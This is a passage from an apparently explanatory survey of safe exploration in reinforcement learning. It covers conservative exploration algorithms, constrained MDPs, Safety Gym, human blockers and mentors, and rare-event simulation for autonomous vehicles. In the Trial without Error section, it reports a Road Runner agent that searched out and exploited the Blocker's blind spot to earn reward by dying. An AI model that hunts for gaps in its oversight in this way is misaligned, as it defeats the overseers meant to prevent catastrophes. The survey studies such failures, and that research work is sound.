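Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, do this by combining two policies within an episode. Their algorithm, StepMix, first works out an optimistic policy, the one that would be best if everything uncertain turned out well. It then builds a series of candidates that follow the baseline for the first $h$ steps and the optimistic policy for the rest. From these it picks the candidate that leaves the baseline earliest while its pessimistic estimate is still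 at least 90. If that estimate is above 90, StepMix uses up the margin by mixing in the next bolder candidate, which leaves the baseline one step sooner. With estimates of 96 and 84, it follows the bolder one at that step with probability

$$\rho = \frac{96-90}{96-84} = 0.5.$$

At first the estimates are so uncertain that the robot stays on the baseline. As it learns more, it can leave the baseline earlier in the day, and eventually it follows the optimistic policy all day.

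In a randomly generated test environment with five states, five actions and three steps per episode, StepMix reached the best policy without breaking the limit. An algorithm that didn't enforce the limit also reached the best policy, but broke the limit in early episodes.

Li and colleagues also describe a simpler version, EpsMix, which picks one of the two policies at random for the whole episode. If its estimates are 100 for the baseline and 0 for the optimistic policy, it picks the optimistic policy with probability 0.1. The expected reward is then 90 every day, but on average one day in ten may earn nothing, as under the cumulative rule. Li and colleagues concede that EpsMix is less conservative in the sense that the policy it picks may itself have an expected reward below the limit.

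Medicine is an obvious case for limiting exploration in each episode, since one patient's recovery doesn't compensate another for a harmful experiment. *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) treats each patient as an episode and gives each one a fixed exploration budget. The algorithm updates its baseline as data come in, so once it has learned of a better treatment, it has to use that treatment or one only slightly worse. Good decisions late in an episode don't restore the budget that earlier bad ones used up.

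If the algorithm always explored at the beginning of treatment and then ran out of budget, it would learn nothing about the later stages. So it stores the state in which it had to stop exploring and resumes when a later patient reaches the same state, piecing together one full exploratory episode from parts of several. Xu and colleagues tested the method on simulated treatment of sepsis and HIV, where it learned about as efficiently as existing algorithms and broke the limit much less often.

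The guarantee depends on two strong assumptions. Every policy must be able to reach every state within half an episode on average, and no single exploratory action may use up more than half the budget. If the actions are doses given to a patient, the second assumption means no single untested dose can be fatal.

### What the limit costs

Li and colleagues quote a lower bound from Yang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, on the regret of any learner that keeps to the cumulative limit:

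$$\Omega\left(\sqrt{H^3SAK} \;+\; \frac{H^3SA\,\Delta_0}{\kappa(\kappa+\Delta_0)}\right).$$

Here $K$ is the number of episodes, $H$ the number of steps in each, $S$ the number of states and $A$ the number of actions, with rewards between 0 and 1 per step. The gap $\Delta_0$ is the best policy's reward per episode minus the baseline's, and $\kappa$ is the tolerated loss per episode, which is 10 in the delivery example. The symbol $\Omega$ means that, apart from a constant factor, no algorithm can guarantee smaller regret in every environment of this size. The first term is the regret from learning without a safety limit. The second is the regret added by the limit, and it does not grow with the number of episodes.

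The second term follows from a short calculation. Write $\xi^2$ for $H^3SA$ and suppose the learner spends $n$ episodes away from the baseline. In a hard enough environment, it falls short of the best policy by about $\xi\sqrt{n}$ over those episodes. The limit lets it fall short by $\kappa+\Delta_0$ in each of them, so the baseline has to cover

$$\xi\sqrt{n} - (\kappa+\Delta_0)\,n,$$

which is largest in the early stages and reaches $\xi^2/4(\kappa+\Delta_0)$. Each baseline episode contributes $\kappa$ towards this. The learner therefore needs about $\xi^2/4\kappa(\kappa+\Delta_0)$ baseline episodes, and it loses $\Delta_0$ in every one compared with the best policy.

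Suppose the best policy earns 120 a day, so that $\Delta_0$ is 20. Lowering the tolerated loss from 10 to 1 makes the safety term about 14 times larger, and lowering it to 0.1 makes the term about 10 times larger again. For very small tolerances the term is close to $H^3SA/\kappa$, so halving the tolerance roughly doubles the term. With no tolerance, running the baseline builds up no surplus, so the learner can never try a policy that might be worse. If the baseline is the best policy, the term is zero, because returning to it loses nothing.

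Li and colleagues call StepMix near-optimal because its regret has the same first term as the lower bound and its safety term, like the lower bound's, doesn't grow with $K$, apart from logarithms. But StepMix's safety term contains $\Delta_0/\kappa^2$ where the lower bound has $\Delta_0/(\kappa(\kappa+\Delta_0))$. In the delivery example, StepMix's expression is 3 times as large at a tolerance of 10 and 21 times as large at a tolerance of 1. The lower bound comes from the weaker cumulative rule, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is unavoidable when every episode must be protected.

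A designer may care more about the data than about regret. Zhu and Kveton (2021), in *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning*, ask how a company can learn as much as possible about every option while keeping a set share of its current policy's reward. A common practice is to follow the current policy most of the time and otherwise choose uniformly at random. Suppose the current policy picks three options 10%, 30% and 60% of the time, and the company wants to keep 80% of its reward. If it knows nothing about the options' rewards, it has to keep at least 80% of each option's present share, because any one of them might be the only one that gives any reward. Mixing in uniform choices can then raise the rarest option's share from 10% to at most 20.5%.

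Zhu and Kveton instead reduce every option's share to 80% of its old value and give the freed probability to the rarest options first. The new shares are 26%, 26% and 48%, so the rarest option yields about a quarter more data under the same guarantee.

### A rare catastrophe fits within the limit

A limit on expected reward can still allow catastrophes if they are rare enough. Suppose a new route scores 110 on a normal day but has a 1% chance of a crash that scores −1,000. Its expected reward is $0.99 \times 110 - 0.01 \times 1{,}000 = 98.9$, well above 90. Even the rule for individual episodes allows the robot to take this route every day, so the small risk adds up as before until a crash is almost certain.

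The designers could make the penalty larger. If the route otherwise earned 100, a penalty above 900 would rule out a 1% risk of a crash, but ruling out a risk of one in a million would take a penalty of about 10 million. Under the cumulative rule, a robot that has to allow for a penalty of $C$ on an untried route needs $9 + C/10$ days on the baseline before its first attempt, which is just over a million days when $C$ is 10 million. After those days the rule would still allow a crash, because the accumulated surplus could offset the penalty.

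Counting surplus reward against a loss also doesn't undo the damage, and a permanently disabled robot can't earn any more surplus. Like most regret guarantees, these guarantees exclude that case by assuming that the robot can be reset or can find a way back. The pessimistic estimates also depend on correct assumptions about what could happen. A neural network trained on a hundred uneventful trips may estimate the new route's value at 110 without indicating the danger.

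### Limits on a separate safety cost

Designers can count accidents separately instead of converting them into lost reward. In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent receives a safety cost $c_t$ at each step as well as the reward $r_t$, and the problem is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t r_t\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t c_t\right] \le d.$$

If each crash counts as 1 and $d$ is 0.01, the robot is allowed an average of one crash in 100 trips, however much reward it collects. As Daoudi and colleagues point out, such a limit also applies to the final policy and may rule out the policy with the most reward. Conservative exploration restricts only the learning, since the best policy always gets at least as much reward as the baseline.

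The Lagrangian method is a common way to train such an agent. It maximises $r_t - \lambda c_t$ and raises the multiplier $\lambda$ whenever the measured cost is above the limit. As in EIPO, the multiplier rises only after the policy has done too badly, so the agent tends to exceed the limit during learning.

Other algorithms keep to the limit from the first episode with high probability. Li and colleagues compare two of them, OptPess-LP and DOPE. Both estimate rewards optimistically and costs pessimistically, and use only policies that meet the limit even on the pessimistic estimate. The designers have to supply a starting policy whose expected cost is strictly below the limit, by some margin $\kappa$, to leave room for exploration. The environment also has to reset after each episode, and the agent has to observe the costs, because a robot that scratches a parked car without noticing would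 count the trip as safe.

In these two guarantees, regret over the whole run is proportional to $1/\kappa$, so halving the margin also doubles the guaranteed regret in every later episode. In a small test with four states, Li and colleagues found that DOPE left the baseline sooner than StepMix but lost more reward overall. OptPess-LP stayed safe but never left the baseline, so it learned nothing useful.

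"Zero violations" in this research means that the expected cost never exceeds $d$. With $d = 0.01$, an algorithm can have no violations and still crash ten times in a thousand trips. Setting $d$ to zero doesn't solve this, because costs can't be negative and so no policy can be strictly below the limit. The margin is then zero, and guarantees that divide by it no longer apply.

### Counting accidents over all of training

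Safety Gym, OpenAI's set of simulated robots, was built around this separation of reward and cost. It has three robots: a simple point, a car and a four-legged machine called Doggo. Each can be set to reach a series of goals, press the right buttons or push a box. Hazardous areas, fragile vases and moving objects are in the way, and contact with them adds to the cost without changing the reward. The layout changes from episode to episode, so an agent can't rely on memorising one safe path.

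Ray and colleagues measured the reward per episode, the cost per episode and the cost rate, which is the average cost per step over all of training. The cost rate matters because a test of the final policies would miss differences in cost during training. Two agents could finish with the same policy, at a cost of 25 per episode, even if one had spent the first half of its training at 200.

In experiments reported in "Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" (2019), agents trained only on reward earned the most reward but had high safety costs. Lagrangian agents came close to the cost limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode but earned much less reward. Constrained Policy Optimization is designed to keep each update within the limit, but it often failed to do so because its approximations were too inaccurate.

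Later work studied how the Lagrangian methods behave during training. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found that the multiplier $\lambda$ reacts too late, so the cost overshoots the limit and then oscillates. They reduced the oscillation by also adjusting $\lambda$ to how fast the cost is changing. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a successor to Safety Gym, added camera images, tasks for several agents and a library of 16 algorithms, and again showed costs oscillating around the limit under plain Lagrangian training.

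These benchmarks are good tests of whether an agent can keep frequent small accidents below a chosen rate, but much weaker tests of whether it can avoid catastrophes. An agent in Safety Gym that runs into a vase continues the episode and has thousands more chances to learn from its mistakes.

### Going only where the way back is known

Another approach limits the states the agent may enter. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) requires that the agent be able to return to where it started with at least a chosen probability, under its current beliefs about the environment. For example, a rover may drive down a slope only if the estimated probability that it can climb back out is high enough. The method also uses an exploration bonus, which can still lead the rover to unfamiliar ground as long as it is likely enough to get back.

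Finding the best exploration policy under this rule is NP-hard, so no known method solves large cases efficiently. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that is easier to check. It guarantees that a policy is safe by their definition, but it also rules out some safe policies. On simulated Martian terrain, their method explored better than classical methods, which assume that a rover can always return.

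An agent that can return may still do harm on the way. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) therefore also requires every state on the path to meet a safety limit. The agent doesn't know in advance whether most states meet it, so it infers this from similar states it has measured. Suppose a rover is safe on slopes of up to 25 degrees, has measured one spot as no steeper than 10 degrees, and knows that the slope can't change by more than 2 degrees per metre. Every spot within 7.5 metres must then be safe.

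The method uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an unmeasured value from nearby measurements and gives a margin of error. The rover starts from a small set of states known to be safe. It adds a new state only if the cautious end of the predicted range meets the safety limit and it can safely get there and back. It then measures where the data would most help enlarge the set. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent never enters an unsafe state and eventually explores everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy.

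Unlike a limit on average reward, this rule does not let good days offset a crash, however many there are. But it works only if danger can be predicted from neighbouring states. Slope usually changes gradually, whereas a patch of ice can make one bridge deadly while every street around it is dry. If the model treats nearby streets as about equally slippery, it will confidently classify the bridge as safe. If it assumes no similarity between streets, the robot cannot use measurements on one street to predict conditions on the next, so it can never leave the streets that somebody has already declared safe.

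## Can the agent ask a person instead of trying the dangerous action?

Somebody who knows the icy bridge could warn the delivery robot before it crashes. Researchers have used such a person in two ways. An overseer checks the actions the agent proposes and blocks those that would cause a catastrophe, so the overseer has to recognise every dangerous proposal. A mentor acts for the agent, or shows it what to do, when the agent is unsure. The mentor only has to behave safely, but the agent has to know when to ask.

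### Blocking the dangerous actions

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested blocking on three Atari games. At each step, a person saw the screen and the action the agent proposed. If the action was catastrophic, the person replaced it with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. Catastrophic actions were those the person would never accept, even at the start of training. For example, a self-driving car may drive too slowly while it is learning, but it may not hit a pedestrian.

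Nobody minds if an Atari agent dies a million times, so the researchers had to decide what would count as a catastrophe.

| Game | Catastrophe | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight |

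Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The researchers chose only catastrophes that a last-moment correction can prevent. In Pong, for example, the agent can move its paddle up just before the paddle enters the forbidden zone. A last-moment correction may not prevent the loss of a point, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier, and an overseer would need to be good at the game to see it.

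The person watched for about four and a half hours while the game ran slowly. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to predict from the screen and the proposed action whether the person would have intervened. They set it to block in doubtful cases, since a missed catastrophe is worse than a needless intervention. The Blocker then replaced the person for 12 to 24 hours, with the game running at normal speed.

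The blocking had to stay on permanently. For comparison, the researchers also trained agents with the penalty but no blocking, and these kept causing catastrophes at a low rate, even in Pong, where the penalty was larger than anything they could gain. In Pong, the cause was forgetting. Even after an agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3. When the researchers stopped training and had the agent always take its top-rated action, it no longer attempted catastrophes. An agent that keeps learning may therefore need fresh examples of a catastrophe long after it has learned to avoid it.

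When a catastrophe earns reward, ordinary exploration amounts to a search for the Blocker's errors. In Road Runner, the agent could earn more points by dying at the right moment, because it then repeated part of the first level, where points are easier to get. An early Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found that it could wait for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen, where the Blocker apparently failed to detect the danger. The agent's death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the training data and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20 but not to zero.

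### The price of watching

Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}},$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs per observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations per attempted catastrophe, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of attempts the Blocker needs as examples. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which comes to about 4.4 hours.

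The agent often attempted catastrophes at first, but $\rho$ rose to around 100,000 once it had learned to avoid them. If the researchers had started with an agent that careful, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. They also considered Montezuma's Revenge, counting every fatal fall from a ledge as a catastrophe. Agents of the time might have needed 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges, and a person would need at least a year to watch that many. At Pong's 0.8 seconds per frame, watching them would take two and a half years without a break.

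The formula implies that the overseer must work longer when the agent is careful. While the overseer is blocking, an attempted catastrophe does no harm and supplies a training example, so Saunders and colleagues suggest agents that explore aggressively early on. An exploration bonus that would be dangerous in an unsupervised robot could reduce the overseer's work here, provided the overseer blocks every catastrophic action.

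They also suggest letting the person take breaks while the agent is in familiar territory. Similarly, Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda that covers work up to 2026, argues that agents should recognise unfamiliar situations and ask for help themselves. Plaut considers constant human supervision impractical as the number of AI systems grows, and notes that people may react too slowly to check every action. An automatic supervisor can fail in unfamiliar situations just as the agent can, as the Road Runner Blocker did.

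He and his collaborators tested this in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent jumps over gaps and enemies to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent collected it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall. The agent could not have learned from its training whether the goal was the coin or the wall.

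In the latest version of the experiment, the agent could hand control to a mentor for the rest of the level. The two best rules for when to do this were simple. Under one, the agent asked for help when even its most likely action had a low probability. Under the other, it asked with the same fixed probability at every step, regardless of the situation, so it was more likely to have asked the longer a level lasted. More sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar situations did no better than choosing at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask. Plaut calls the results "moderate success at best". He notes that the fixed-probability rule works only because running to the wrong place does no harm in CoinRun. Where early mistakes do harm, as for a robot crossing an icy bridge, the agent may ask too late.

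### A mentor who does the exploring

An agent can also decide when to ask by estimating how much it would learn. Cohen and colleagues designed such an agent, Mentee, in response to their theorem that an agent which tries everything ends up destroyed or incapacitated. Mentee leaves all deliberate exploration to a mentor, who picks the action whenever Mentee defers.

Mentee starts with a probability for every computable environment and for each policy the mentor might have. Let $V_{m,k}$ be the information that Mentee expected, $k$ steps ago, to gain from $m$ steps under the mentor's control. This covers both the environment and the mentor's policy. Mentee converts each of these estimates into a number between 0 and 1,

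$$p_{m,k} = \min\left(\frac{\eta V_{m,k}}{m},\; 1\right),$$

where $\eta$ is a constant that sets how readily it defers. For each length $m$ it averages the latest $m$ of these numbers, counting any from before the start of the run as zero. After the history $h_{<t}$, it defers with probability

$$\beta(h_{<t}) = \sum_{m=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{m(m+1)}\cdot\frac{p_{m,0}+p_{m,1}+\dots+p_{m,m-1}}{m}.$$ The sum covers stretches of every length because some facts only come to light after several steps in a row. Single steps carry half of the total weight, stretches of two steps a sixth, and stretches of three a twelfth. The estimates from recent steps keep the probability up once the mentor has started, so that the mentor has a chance to finish a stretch.

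Suppose $\eta$ is 0.1, and Mentee expects 2 bits of information from the mentor's next step and nothing from later ones. If its recent estimates were the same, it defers with probability about 13%. If it expects 0.02 bits instead, the probability falls to about 0.13%. When it does not defer, it takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs.

Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the chance of deferring goes to zero and Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor:

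$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\left[V^{\pi^M}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi^h}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\right] \ge 0.$$

Here $\mu$ is the true environment, $\pi^M$ is Mentee's policy and $\pi^h$ is the mentor's. The proof assumes that Mentee considers the true environment and the mentor's true policy possible from the start, and that it discounts distant rewards in the usual way or a similar one. Mentee begins with finite uncertainty, so it can gain only a finite amount of information. If it kept deferring with more than some fixed probability, it would keep gaining information forever. Once the mentor has nothing left to teach, Mentee can predict the results of both policies, and it would switch to the mentor's if that were better.

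This makes the exploration as safe as the mentor, but not the agent as a whole. Mentee may still enter a trap while pursuing reward because it has wrong beliefs about an unfamiliar place. Like asymptotic optimality, the guarantee applies only from wherever Mentee has ended up, even if that is a trap.

The researchers tested Mentee in a 10-by-10 grid with walls, reward dispensers and traps that gave −30 at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than its mentor or any of three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor in 6.7% of steps. The test suited Mentee because the actual mentor was on its list of possible mentors, which contained only policies that choose at random among some of the four directions in each cell.

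In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning (2019), as Cohen and colleagues describe it, the agent takes an action in a given state only if it has seen the mentor take that action there. Plaut and colleagues report that even a mediocre mentor is enough for the agent to reach optimal reward in the long run, if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. This is a stronger result than Mentee's, but it requires a finite number of states and of hypotheses about the environment, and the bound on regret grows in proportion to the number of states. A robot on real streets never meets exactly the same combination of traffic, weather and light twice, so it would have to ask the mentor every time.

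### The chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether

An agent that never sees the same situation twice has to transfer what the mentor did in one situation to others like it. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, work out when it can do this safely. They leave task reward aside at first. At each step $t$ the agent observes a situation $x_t$ and either takes an action $y_t$ or asks the mentor, who then shows it the right action. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The probability of getting through all $T$ steps is the product

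$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t).$$

A payoff of 0.999 at every step looks excellent on average, but over 1,000 steps the product is only 37%. Plaut and colleagues therefore define regret by comparing products:

$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t),$$

where $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy. They want the whole of this difference to go to zero as $T$ grows, whereas ordinary regret only has to shrink on average per step. Risk can't decrease as a run goes on, but $T$ is the planned length of the run, and an agent facing a longer run can be more careful from the start. They also want the number of questions to grow more slowly than $T$, so that the agent becomes self-sufficient.

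The agent never observes the payoffs, because in practice people see whether a catastrophe has happened but not how likely it was. Everything this agent learns therefore comes from the mentor's answers.

To carry an answer over to a new situation, the agent relies on an assumption called local generalization. For some constant $L$ and any two situations $x$ and $x'$,

$$\left|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\right| \le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

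In words, an agent in $x$ that does what the mentor would do in a similar situation $x'$ is almost as safe as if it did what the mentor would do in $x$. Suppose only the temperature matters at the bridge, $L$ is 0.01 per degree, and the mentor crossed at 3 degrees. If the robot crosses at 2 degrees, its chance of catastrophe is at most one percentage point higher than if it had done what the mentor would do at 2 degrees.

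This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of questions an algorithm asks grows more slowly than the number of steps, its worst-case expected regret goes to 1. In the worst case, the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided, even if the agent knows $L$ and all the future situations in advance.

For example, suppose an agent takes a million steps, with $L$ equal to 1 and situations drawn at random from a line divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe. The other has a risk that is zero at the edges of the section and rises to 1 in 20,000 in the middle. The safe action varies from section to section, so the agent can't use an answer about one section to work out which action is safe in another. An agent that asks 1,000 questions has to guess in at least 9,000 sections.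 It then takes the risky action in about 450,000 steps, with an average risk of 1 in 40,000 each time. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

If each step had its own section, local generalization would force the risks to be so small that an agent that was always wrong would still have at least a 61% chance of surviving. The proof therefore uses a number of sections that grows faster than the number of questions but more slowly than the number of steps.

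### When the mentor's policy can be learned

The mentor in that example follows a rule with no pattern. Plaut and colleagues show that the agent can succeed if it knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn. They measure simplicity in two ways, and the class only has to be simple by one of them.

The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent who chooses the situations one by one can force on the best possible learner. If it is finite, the theorem allows the situations to arrive in any order. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations to which the class can assign two actions in every possible combination. Rules of the form "cross if the temperature is above some threshold" have a VC dimension of 1, but their Littlestone dimension is infinite because an opponent can keep choosing temperatures close to the true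 threshold. So if only the VC dimension is finite, the theorem also requires the situations to be "$\sigma$-smooth", which means that no set of situations is more than $1/\sigma$ times as likely as it would be under a uniform distribution.

The algorithm asks the mentor for two reasons. It asks at random with a small probability and uses the answers to give more weight to policies that agree with the mentor. This limits how often the agent acts differently from the mentor. At every other step, it picks a policy according to these weights. The agent takes the action that policy proposes if the mentor took the same action in a similar enough situation among the answers it keeps for comparison. Otherwise, it asks. This limits the damage when the agent is wrong. If the agent departs from the mentor in 50 steps, each time within 0.001 of a relevant answer, and $L$ is 0.1, the added risk over the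 entire run is at most $50 \times 0.1 \times 0.001$, or 0.5%.

With two possible actions, $n$ features describing each situation and a policy class of dimension $d$, the expected regret is

$$O\!\left(\frac{dL}{\sigma}\,T^{-1/(2n+1)}\log T\right),$$

which goes to zero, while the number of questions grows more slowly than $T$. (The factor $\sigma$ plays no part when the Littlestone dimension is finite, and the result extends to more than two actions.) Local generalization is still necessary. If every departure from the mentor's action were fatal, the agent would need a perfect record, and the researchers prove that it can't achieve one even with a finite VC dimension and smooth situations.

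### Earning reward where mistakes are permanent

The 2024 paper left open whether an agent could also earn high reward in an environment with irreversible actions and no resets. In their 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues prove that it can, under the same conditions on the mentor's policy. They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would earn in a separate run from the same starting point. By this measure, an agent that enters Hell when the mentor would have gone to Heaven loses nearly everything, whereas the mistake would not count against a guarantee like Mentee's.

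The proof reuses the earlier kind of algorithm unchanged. Each time the agent departs from the mentor, it may shift the probabilities of the states it reaches next. Local generalization now limits each shift, and the proof counts it as a small risk of catastrophe. If these risks add up to 0.1% over the whole run, then at any step the probability that the agent is in any given set of states differs from the mentor's by at most 0.1%. Being in worse states therefore lowers its expected reward at that step by at most 0.1% of the maximum. The total regret is at most $T+1$ times the summed risk, so if that sum goes to zero as $T$ grows, the average regret per step does too.

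Both regret and the number of questions grow roughly as

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}.$$

For a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, this comes to about 32,000 questions with one feature, 534,000 with ten and 934,000 with a hundred. The agent has to ask about every region of the space of situations, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of features. Safety also improves very slowly. With ten features, the factor multiplying the summed risk falls to a tenth only after $10^{22}$ steps. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use and suggest that starting with recorded data could greatly reduce the need for questions.

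### What the mentor has to be like

All these guarantees are relative to the mentor. If the mentor takes a 1 in 100,000 risk at every step, the chance of getting through a million steps is about 1 in 22,000, and an agent that matches the mentor does no better. Plaut and colleagues argue that a high-stakes application should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid the application if no such mentor exists. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an existing system could be the mentor instead of a person if people trust it to be safe, even if it performs poorly. Supervision would then take much less human effort.

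The theorems also assume that the mentor answers before the agent acts. Saunders and colleagues had to slow their games down for the overseer, and they rule out having a person block actions in inherently fast tasks. Plaut proposes that an agent do nothing, or follow a safe fallback policy, until help arrives. A delivery robot can do this by stopping in front of a bridge, but a car that hits ice at full speed has no safe way to wait.

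Stopping can help where it is possible. In tests that Plaut describes, 12 language models worked through 144 simulated tasks with tools such as web browsers. When the models were instructed to quit if they could not rule out negative consequences, their average safety score rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, and their helpfulness fell by 0.03. The experiment did not establish whether quitting raised the safety score or whether any reminder to be careful would have raised it as much.

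An overseer has to recognise dangerous actions, while a mentor only has to avoid them. Cohen and colleagues concede that blocking is better than Mentee if the person can recognise risky actions as they come up, because it interferes least with an agent that is otherwise doing well, but they doubt that people can do this in complex environments. An experienced driver may never have tried some dangerous combination of manoeuvres because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and may not see the danger when an agent proposes it. As a mentor, the same driver explores safely by not trying it. But nobody checks the actions Mentee takes on its own, which could include that combination.

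Similarity is probably the weakest assumption. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray, where one of 3 millimetres and one of 3.1 usually carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumps at exactly 3 millimetres, a good measure of distance would have to put the two far apart. The agent doesn't need to know how to describe situations in full, but it does need exact distances to the earlier ones. A dry street and an icy one may look almost the same on the robot's camera. If the robot's measure of distance places them close together, the robot won't ask for help. The CoinRun results suggest that existing detectors can miss a small visible change that alters what the agent should do.

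Some protection is possible even without a mentor. Plaut describes a 2026 result he proved with Liaw for an agent that chooses between its trained policy and a safe fallback. The agent tries the trained policy only in situations close to familiar ones, and it allows a wider range in longer runs. Its average regret goes to zero if rewards change gradually from one situation to another and the situations are independent draws from a fixed distribution. An icy bridge among dry streets breaks the first condition because rewards change abruptly there.

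### As good as the mentor, but perhaps no better

Suppose the mentor always drives a route worth 10 and has never tried one worth 12. A robot that copies the mentor perfectly has zero regret as Plaut and colleagues define it, but it earns 2 less than it could on every trip. Their algorithm learns only from the mentor's answers and ignores the rewards it receives, so it cannot discover the loss.

Mentee uses its rewards, and it beat its randomly moving mentor by returning to dispensers that the mentor would have wandered away from. But it has no incentive to explore places the mentor never visits, and goes there only if its current beliefs already make the trip look worthwhile. Kosoy's agent can reach the best policy because its mentor takes the best action at least occasionally. If the mentor picks the better route once in 1,000 trips, the agent needs 1,000 demonstrations on average to see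 it once.

The agent would learn more from a more adventurous mentor, but the mentor would then bear the risk of exploring. Cohen and colleagues leave open whether, in general environments, any guarantee stronger than matching a mentor is possible without dooming the agent. A mentor who never crashes supplies no data about crashes, so the robot can learn which streets to avoid, but not how a skid begins or how to recover from one.

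## Can the agent learn about catastrophes from simulations, models and records?

A simulated robot can skid off an icy bridge a thousand times without hurting anyone, providing data about crashes that a careful mentor never supplies. Designers can also let an agent learn from a model trained on safe behaviour, from records of past accidents, or from a copy of the place where it will work. These methods let the agent learn about dangers without exploring them in the real episode, but any of them may leave out the danger that matters.

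### Making rare crashes common

In a realistic traffic simulator, crashes are as rare as they are on the road. Suppose another car cuts in dangerously on one trip in 10,000, and the car under test crashes in 1% of those cases. One trip in a million would then end in a crash. A reasonable estimate of the crash rate requires about 25 crashes, which would take about 25 million simulated trips to collect.

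Importance sampling needs far fewer trips. The testers make dangerous events more frequent and count each crash for less. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of trip $x$ in natural traffic and $q(x)$ its probability in the altered traffic, and let $c(x)$ be 1 if the trip ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. The true crash rate is

$$\sum_x p(x)\,c(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,c(x),$$

so testers who draw trips from the altered traffic still get the right answer on average if they give each crash the weight $p(x)/q(x)$. If they put the cut-in into half of all trips, the car crashes once in 200 trips, and 25 crashes take only 5,000 trips. Each crash has a weight of 1/5,000, so the estimate is again one in a million.

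*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a test of this kind, with natural traffic modelled on real-world driving data. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) explains how the traffic is altered. The method picks out the vehicle best placed to endanger the car under test and lets all the others drive normally. It then draws that vehicle's manoeuvre $u$ in situation $s$ from a mixture,

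$$q(u\mid s) = w\,p(u\mid s) + (1-w)\,\kappa(u\mid s),$$

where $\kappa$ favours manoeuvres with a high predicted danger and $w$ is a number between 0 and 1.

The predictions of danger come from a stand-in for the car and may be wrong. Keeping some natural behaviour in the mixture limits the effect of such errors, since no single manoeuvre can have a weight above $1/w$. In the example, a trip without a cut-in has a weight of about 2, but a crash on just one of those trips would raise the estimate to about 400 times its previous value. Testers who have overlooked a kind of accident therefore still get the right answer on average, but any one estimate may be far too high if the accident occurs or far too low if it does not.

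*TeraSim* (2025), which presents a traffic simulator, cites earlier studies in which such methods estimated collision rates $10^3$ to $10^5$ times faster. The simulator uses data on real safety-critical events to set how often each kind of danger occurs, so that its accident rate matches the real one.

These methods measure how safe a finished car is, but an agent could also train on the altered trips. It would need the same weights to learn some things but not others. Suppose that crawling lowers reward by 1 per trip and prevents a crash that scores −1,000. In natural traffic the crash risk lowers expected reward by only 0.001 per trip, so crawling is a bad choice. In the altered traffic the risk lowers it by 5, and an agent that ignored the weights would learn to crawl everywhere. The agent wouldn't need the weights to learn how to brake once another car has begun to cut in, because the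 best response doesn't depend on how often cut-ins happen.

The weights correct only for changes the testers made on purpose. If the simulator assumes dangerous cut-ins happen on one trip in 10,000 but they really happen on one in 1,000, the estimate will be ten times too low, however many trips the testers simulate. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) argues that rare-event simulation commonly relies on simplified probability models, which can make the simulated traffic less realistic.

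### Judging behaviour that never happened

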